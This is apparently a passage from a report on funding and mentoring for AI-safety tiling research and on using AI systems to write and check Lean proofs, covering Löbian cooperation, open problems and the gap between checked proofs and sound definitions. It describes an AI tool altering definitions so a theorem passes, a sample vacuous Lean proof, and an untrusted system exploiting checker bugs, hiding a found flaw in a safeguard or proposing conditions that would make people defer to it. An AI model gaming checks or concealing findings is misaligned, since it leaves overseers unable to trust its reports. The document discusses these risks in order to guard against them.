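Demski's first two years outside MIRI show how much time the search for money can take. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that in the first half of 2024 he spent much of his research time on the decision about the team's future, and later on applying for grants and looking for a job. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue the same research. After a little over a month without a job, he opened a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge a monthly sum.

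The highest pledge he offered at first was $50 a month, and a reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. Two hundred would pay $120,000 a year. Other readers urged him to offer larger amounts, and someone soon signed up for $500. In 2025 he obtained grants and donations that funded his research for that year and 2026. In January 2026 he began raising money for 2027 through Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and said he could continue for longer than the grants alone would allow.

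Demski, an established researcher, was able to keep working after leaving MIRI, though he has to raise money again every year or two. Highly secretive work there had left him feeling burned out, and he thought the secrecy had slowed the research by cutting it off from feedback. Leaving also gave him some freedom, and he has since written and taught much more in public. A new institution would do well to allow this.

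### A month in a château

By 2026 AFFINE was mainly training newcomers. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to bring about 35 people to a château in the Czech countryside for a month. With up to $1,616,120, AFFINE would also support about ten of them for another eleven months. A private donor paid for the month, and thirty people took part from late April to late May, at a budgeted cost of about $6,000 each.

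The organizers estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44 percent of the value of the whole plan, and that another $60,000 would raise that to 70 percent by paying for a minimal fellowship. When a commenter questioned the size of the jump, one organizer said the money would cover very small stipends and cheap accommodation for roughly three to seven people, and conceded that the estimate was probably too high. The organizers were still raising money for the fellowship in February, and it was still only a plan after the seminar.

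*AFFINE a retrospective* explains why the organizers ran such a seminar. Most training programs expect results within months, and funders reward work that is easy to assess. A newcomer who might be able to rethink the foundations therefore has good reason to pick a smaller problem that is already clearly stated. The organizers told participants that they would not judge them on output, but found that people didn't believe it and kept trying to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant recalled that the organizers made everyone stop halfway through because participants were putting far too much effort into presentable results.

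This approach makes it difficult to tell whether the seminar worked. A month later, participants rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. The organizers were pleased but put little weight on such ratings, rightly, because people can enjoy a month of discussion without becoming able to prove anything new. The program also covered alignment theory in general, and some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication, so only a few of the thirty are likely to take up embedded agency.

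In a later appeal for funds, AFFINE reported that it had scheduled a second seminar for January and that a long-term aim was a permanent hub to create and support several research organizations. The three members of its core team were asking for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. Demski's mentoring page at MATS lists his affiliation as AFFINE, but an organization this short of money can't promise him or anyone else a career.

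### Whether people or money are scarcer

Many newcomers are interested. AFFINE received so many applications for the seminar that it opened an online version, according to *Applications open for the online wing of the AFFINE*. Iliad, which organizes the conferences where Demski published his two papers, planned a five-day meeting on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University for March 2026. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) expected about 35 people to attend.

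Few people have the skills for this work. Demski writes on his MATS page that an applicant's fit for his project is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. With each skill rated out of ten, someone with a 9 in philosophy and a 2 in mathematics would score 18, while someone with a 5 in each would score 25. A fellow who is weak in mathematics would struggle to write or check proofs, and one who is weak in philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

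It is also unclear how to teach these skills. Johannes Mayer, commenting on AFFINE's proposal, objected that the organizers had no model of what makes someone good at alignment research. In his experience, students avoid the hard problems by solving easier ones or by studying more mathematics, since learning linear algebra may be difficult but the path is clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that the seminar would try to teach participants to stay with a confusing problem, but that he didn't expect most of them to acquire this skill. He thought learning the existing work first would at least show them which approaches fail and why.

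The AI Safety Camp project is a small example of newcomers becoming colleagues. Two of its four participants became Demski's coauthors, and AFFINE announced one of them, Paul Rapoport, as a mentor for its seminar a year later, though it did not name him among the mentors it thanked afterwards. Four participants are too few to estimate a success rate, and the two coauthors may have been unusually capable to begin with.

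The number of experienced mentors limits how often this can happen. Demski has mentored for AI Safety Camp, MATS and AFFINE, so adding another program may only divide his time further. The seminar's organizers also found too few good mentors. They built an app in which participants could offer to explain topics to one another, and most of the learning happened that way. This works for material that a participant already understands, but it helps less with judging whether a new assumption is reasonable, because that takes someone who has seen many assumptions fail.

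Experienced people therefore seem scarcer than money or newcomers, and a shared agenda seems the field's least urgent need. But the shortages of money and experience are linked, because people become experienced by staying for years, and donors have so far been more willing to fund a newcomer's first month or an established researcher than the years in between. Both main programs that train people for Demski's work also depend partly on Tallinn. The recommendations in the 2025 round included $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, $110,000 of it conditional on matching donations, and $289,000 for MATS. Neither amount is specifically for embedded agency, and neither would keep a promising student in the field after the program ended.

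The most useful next grant would probably go to someone like Norman Hsia or Rapoport, who have finished one project and would need two or three years of pay to become mentors. At $150,000 a year each, three years for both would cost $900,000, a little over half of what the seven grants totaled in 2025. An institution would make that easier because it could use its reserves to cover the gap if one researcher's grant didn't arrive, which a person who depends on separate yearly grants usually can't do.

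## Using AI systems to do the mathematics

Even with Hsia and Rapoport as mentors, only a handful of people would be working on trust in successors. AI systems could make up for part of the shortage by doing some of the mathematics. The person who drafted the open letter against closing MIRI's team had this in mind. Under this plan, the researchers stay in the field and keep their problems well organized. Once AI systems are capable enough, people choose what to prove and the systems write the proofs.

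In 2025 Demski thought that AI models could help with tiling if they produced fewer false proofs. He thought the models of the time were worse than useless because they produced answers that looked good rather than answers that were correct. A false proof makes more work than no proof, since somebody has to find the mistake.

A proof checker such as Lean rejects any proof with a missing or false step, however convincing it looks. Demski's first proof about communicating agents was wrong, and the note on replacing omniscience with experience relies on a lemma that fails for inferior actions. Anyone writing out either argument in Lean would have got stuck at the faulty step.

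Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, notes that AI systems now take part in mathematical discovery. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart.

AI proofs can also be cheap. Willison (2026) described ten proofs of results on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. An unreleased OpenAI model found the proofs, and OpenAI published them with Lean versions. The company said each cost under $2,000. At $2,000 each, a donor could pay for 75 attempts with the $150,000 that a researcher might cost in a year. Some would fail, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

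Demski's condition has therefore been met for any statement that someone can write down exactly. But he thought the subject needed conceptual work as well as proofs, and he compared the help he hoped for to robots doing the heavy lifting on a job.

### Löbian cooperation in Lean

AI agents have already helped with one part of this subject by writing most of a Lean formalization of Löbian cooperation, in which two programs like FairBot cooperate because of Löb's theorem. The formalization is described in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). FairBot can search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, so the paper uses a version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which considers only proofs of at most $k$ symbols.

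Critch, Dennis and Russell had studied such programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) and listed open problems about them. They assumed a proof system with convenient properties without choosing a particular one. For example, the system can check a proof inside itself in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, $S$, which adds two constants to ordinary arithmetic, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". An axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which.

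That choice settles one of the open problems, which asks what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). The argument has four steps:

1. Take any proof in $S$ and exchange the two constants throughout. The result is still a proof, and it has the same length, because nothing in the axioms tells the constants apart.
2. Exchanging the two actions in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. By step 1, a search by either program succeeds exactly when the exchanged search by the other one does.
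3. When the two meet, they must therefore do opposite things. If DupocBot cooperates, CupodBot defects, and if DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates.
4. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, and $S$ proves only true statements. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates alone, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every $k$. Most of the ingenuity is in the definitions. If the axiom had explicitly set "cooperate" equal to 0, exchanging the constants would have made it false, and step 1 would have failed. The names $S$ uses for programs needed similar care. A program's code is a long number that contains neither constant, so exchanging the constants would have left it unchanged. Each program was therefore given a name that contains the constants and becomes the other program's name when the constants are exchanged. The result is a theorem about $S$,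 and a system without this symmetry would need a different argument.

People designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models produced most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that whenever $S$ has a proof of some length, $S$ can also prove that it does, with a second proof whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the first's. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* had assumed a stronger version of this. Few people would spend years writing out such a proof to remove an assumption that most readers were willing to grant. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, gives some idea of how much the agents can do alone. The paper proves by hand what happens in each of the 45 pairings among nine programs, and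 an automated pipeline proved 40 of these results again without help.

The formalization also corrected a published mistake. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. The 2022 paper gave an example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but for large enough $k$, DIMCID defects against everyone. Suppose there were a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" would also be provable, whatever the opponent does, because the first half is false. DIMCID would find a proof of that statement and defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would thus make it defect, and by the bounded form of Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

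### What a failed search costs to prove

The formalization settles 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in its main results. The other nine depend on an open question about proof length, which also matters for successors.

The difficulty is that a program may do something only because it failed to find a proof. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most $k$ symbols, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so there is no such proof and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most $k$ symbols, even though an exhaustive search of proofs up to that length would establish it.

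Suppose DupocBot plays against a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. The other program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must find a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the other program's search through all proofs of at most $k$ symbols finds nothing. If such a proof exists, then $S$ can also prove, in about $k$ symbols, that none of its own proofs of about that length ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether $S$ can do that.

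An agent that judges a successor can run into the same problem. In the suggester-verifier design, the successor uses a safe fallback whenever it finds no valid proof. To establish that its successor will use the fallback, an agent has to prove that the successor's search fails, and that proof may be too long for the agent to find. For an agent with unlimited resources, this becomes the familiar difficulty of proving consistency, and the usual remedy is a stronger theory. A limited agent can only be given a larger search budget, and its successor's search may then be larger too.

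### Two hundred pages in a night

Levine has tried to supply AI safety with problems that mathematicians can start on right away. In July 2026 he had the model Claude Fable 5 write open problems overnight, and it produced about 200 pages. He then told another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reject any that weren't open, weren't well posed or had no plausible bearing on AI safety. The remaining problems became the core of a public repository called MAIS, for Math for AI Safety.

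During this check, Sol found a gap in the proof of Critch's bounded Löb theorem, which a logic journal had published seven years earlier, in 2019. The theorem implies that two DupocBots cooperate. Sol proposed a repair, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's hypotheses at the end of July.

The first problem in the repository, MAIS-01, asks for a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of lengths. Write $S \vdash_{\le k} Q$ if $S$ proves $Q$ in at most $k$ symbols, $\Box P$ for "$S$ proves $P$", and $|P|$ for the length of $P$. The problem is to find the smallest $F$ for which

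$$S \vdash_{\le k} (\Box P \rightarrow P) \quad \text{implies} \quad S \vdash_{\le F(k,|P|)} P.$$

In words, the question is how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might be, given a short proof of its premise. The answer would show how large a proof-length limit an agent needs before Löbian reasoning helps it. A theorem that two programs cooperate "for all sufficiently large $k$" doesn't help someone who has to build them with a particular $k$. If $k$ is too small, each program may reach its limit before it finds the proof, in which case both defect.

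MAIS-01 appears to still be open. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bounded Löb theorem for $S$, which shows that a threshold exists, but they didn't compute one. Their bound on the work needed to check a proof inside $S$ grows as the sixteenth power of the proof's length. This is good enough for the theorem because the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length grows like a power of the logarithm of $k$. But the threshold it gives could be far too large to use. If the argument needed $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ symbols and had to fit within $k$, for example, it would need over $10^{20}$ symbols when $k$ was a million, and it would not fit until $k$ was about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The true threshold may be much lower, since 16 is only an upper bound on the power. Levine suggests starting modestly, by running a bounded proof search in a weak system for two given programs and recording the smallest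 $k$ at which they cooperate.

This is a good problem for an AI system because anyone can recognize a solution. Demski expects cooperation to play a part in tiling results, so a solution would also help him, but only if he wants his agents to search for proofs. He now works on agents that use probabilities instead, and bounded search hardly matters for such agents.

### Reports from people who invent theory

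Researchers who are still looking for the right theory have been less impressed. In 2026 a close collaborator of David Lorell, apparently Wentworth, reported that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model at least once a day. The two of them found that models worked best as an improved search engine, when the problem depended on a known fact. The models occasionally completed a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense, and they had sped up coding dramatically. For anything new they were almost always useless, because they strung together relevant-sounding words without making sense.

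When someone asked whether Fable and Sol, the models released that summer, were any different, the reply was that tests were still going on. The new models were clearly better at what earlier models could already do, but there was no conclusion yet about their ability to develop new theory.

The account comes from only one pair of researchers. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only look things up. But that problem was 80 years old, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. Lorell and his collaborator want help earlier, before anyone knows what the theorem should be.

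There isn't a good way to measure that kind of help. One group of mathematicians tests AI systems on problems that their colleagues have solved but not published. The group tests only proofs because it has no concrete proposal for testing whether a system can come up with interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks. It is therefore harder to tell whether AI systems are getting better at definitions than whether they are getting better at proofs.

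### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. Levine gives the example of an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the user had in mind.

The UDT 1.0 theorem could go wrong in the same way. It says that for every rewrite $m$, some ordinary action is worth at least as much as $m$. If $V$ is the agent's expected utility and $N$ the set of ordinary actions, an AI system might submit this Lean file:

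```
def N : Set Action := Set.univ

theorem tiles (m : Action) : ∃ a ∈ N, V m ≤ V a :=
  ⟨m, Set.mem_univ m, le_refl (V m)⟩
```

The first line defines $N$ as the set of *all* actions, including rewrites. The theorem then states that some action in $N$ is worth at least as much as $m$, and the proof uses $m$ itself as that action. Lean accepts the proof, which needs none of the theorem's five assumptions. The result also holds for the updating agent in the counterfactual mugging, which pays $1 to be rewritten. That agent is the standard example of one that does not trust itself, so the proof is valid but does not establish anything about tiling.

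In three lines the trick is obvious. In 100,000 lines it might not be, and it does happen. A mathematician who has been through MATS, and who has seen an AI coding tool change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove, has applied for money to formalize AI safety research in a way that guards against this. The work would go as follows:

1. A person writes a short article that contains only the definitions and the statements of theorems or conjectures, in ordinary mathematical language, and notes any differences from the original source.
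2. The same person writes these statements in Lean, without AI assistance. In this *target file*, the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder, stands in for each difficult proof. The file also contains some simple lemmas that ought to be true if the definitions are right.
3. An AI system fills in the proofs in a separate *solution file*.
4. A tool called Comparator verifies that the solution proves the statements in the target file and hasn't changed them.

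The three-line proof would fail at the last step if the person had defined $N$ correctly. The test lemmas should reveal a wrong definition. A suitable lemma is that, for the updating agent, paying for the rewrite is worth more than anything in $N$. This is easy to prove with the right definition, because the agent gets $44 with the rewrite and nothing without it, but with the wrong definition it is false, so no AI system will be able to prove it.

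Another useful lemma would exhibit an agent that satisfies all five assumptions at once. If the assumptions contradict one another, no agent can satisfy them and the theorem is only vacuously true. This check is more important for the UDT 1.0 theorem than for most, because its premises are in tension with one another.

People can check work of this kind only if the statements are much shorter than the proofs. The formalization of Löbian cooperation met this condition: everything else in it depends on ten definitions, so a reader who wants to trust the results can concentrate on those. Demski's theorems meet it too. The cost would be small. The developers of a Lean library for economics report that formalizing a paper uses a little less than a week's allowance on a $200-a-month AI subscription, or roughly $50. The MATS graduate asked for $7,000 for two months' work, or up to $30,000 for six,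 and the application had attracted no bids.

Mathematicians outside AI safety have reached a similar view of who should do what. In October 2026, 32 of them met for two days at Harvard, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that experts in each subject guide the building of that subject's formal libraries. Tiling has very few experts. Formalization would save them from checking proofs, but they would have to check definitions, which nobody else can do.

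### Theorems nobody wanted

The applicant conceded the larger problem that theoretical AI safety mostly lacks good definitions and has few good conjectures to prove. There is no agreed definition of a safe AI system to prove theorems about.

An unlimited supply of proofs wouldn't solve this, as the history of the UDT 1.0 theorem shows. Demski and his coauthors already had a valid theorem based on Policy Coordination, but they looked for a better one because the first assumed too much of what they wanted to prove. A proof checker such as Lean would have accepted both theorems, so it couldn't have shown that a better one was needed.

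A current conjecture is that a few more conditions on an agent's beliefs would give a tiling theorem for UDT with logical induction. An AI system given this conjecture as it stands could easily succeed by adding the condition that the agent never expects to gain from rewriting itself, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. It might also find conditions that are less obviously circular, and people would have to read each set and decide whether an agent could plausibly meet them. Stating in advance which conditions are acceptable would be a large part of solving the problem.

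Some tasks are closer to being ready for an AI system. A person could ask it to repair the faulty lemma in the note on omniscience, or to prove that no repair is possible. They could also relax the restriction to rewrites that change a single response, allowing two responses and then ten, and ask the system to prove each version or find an agent that violates it. Eisenstat's theorem covers a fixed number of turns, and one can ask precisely how fast that number may grow. These questions have definite answers, and each answer would remove or confirm an assumption that people have already called too strong.

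Another risk is that AI systems will be used first on the problems that are easiest to state. A doctoral student of Marcus Hutter's has published a long list of open problems about AIXI, including determining more exactly how far from computable a reflective oracle has to be. An AI system could start on this now. A solution would be good mathematics, but Demski had already ruled out reflective oracles for studying trust in successors.

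Nobody seems to keep a list of the open problems that matter most for successors. In an online discussion titled *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a commenter recalled that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI had tried to divide alignment into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. After MIRI mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time, the commenter was no longer sure which problems were still open and seemed to matter. Levine's repository is the closest thing to such a list, but AI systems wrote its problems and an AI system judged their relevance.

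An AI system's judgment about which problems in the repository matter is hard to check. Someone would have to compare it with expert opinion, and experts on tiling might disagree. Payor thinks that whatever works with probabilities can be made to work in logic, while Demski has lost interest in the logical approach, so the two people best qualified to judge a proposal about proof lengths could give it opposite labels. For now, people have little basis for relying on the system's judgment. The problems may still be good, and a mathematician can find out by reading them.

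### Asking an untrusted system about trust

Relying on AI systems to work out when AI systems deserve trust is somewhat circular, because people who already had grounds to trust the answer wouldn't need to ask.

For proofs, the circularity is easy to avoid. Duclaux and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter where a proof came from once it has been accepted by Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step. The AI system is the suggester here, the clever component that nobody fully trusts, and the kernel is the verifier. The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply, because people vouch for the kernel from outside. A capable system might exploit a bug in the kernel, but independent checkers can check the same proof, which would then have to get past all of them.

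The checker does not protect against a badly chosen statement. Suppose people ask an AI system for conditions under which they should defer to it, and it proposes the condition that its probabilities have been accurate on every question they could check. It then proves, correctly, that deferring on questions of that kind does better than not deferring. A system that is accurate only when people can check it would also satisfy the condition. The theorem would be true, but a hurried reader could take it as a reason to defer on questions people can't check.

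A checker also can't detect what a system leaves out. If the system reports that it looked for a flaw in some safeguard and found none, there is no proof to check. There may be no flaw, the system may not have looked hard, or it may have found a flaw and not reported it. Failed searches pose the same problem for DupocBot, but a human reader has less information, because DupocBot at least has an exact description of what the other program searched for.

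Demski thought that if people understood when they could justifiably trust an AI system, they would have a formal target to aim for. He rejected the idea that the purpose of tiling was to have an AI solve its own alignment problem. People then have to define trust themselves, and an untrusted system can prove theorems about that definition without much danger.

An untrusted system could also help find faults in what people have written, because a fault is usually easy to confirm once found. For example, Payor's definition of a good successor works for the chocolate, but when the goal is to get a button pressed, it approves an agent that hands the job on forever. Someone had to think of trying the definition on the button. An AI system could try a new definition on thousands of small cases and report any agent that satisfies it while doing something no one would want. A person could check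 each reported case in a few minutes without trusting the system. Sol's discovery of the gap in Critch's proof was a success of this kind, because Critch could look at the step and see that it was wrong without relying on the model's authority.
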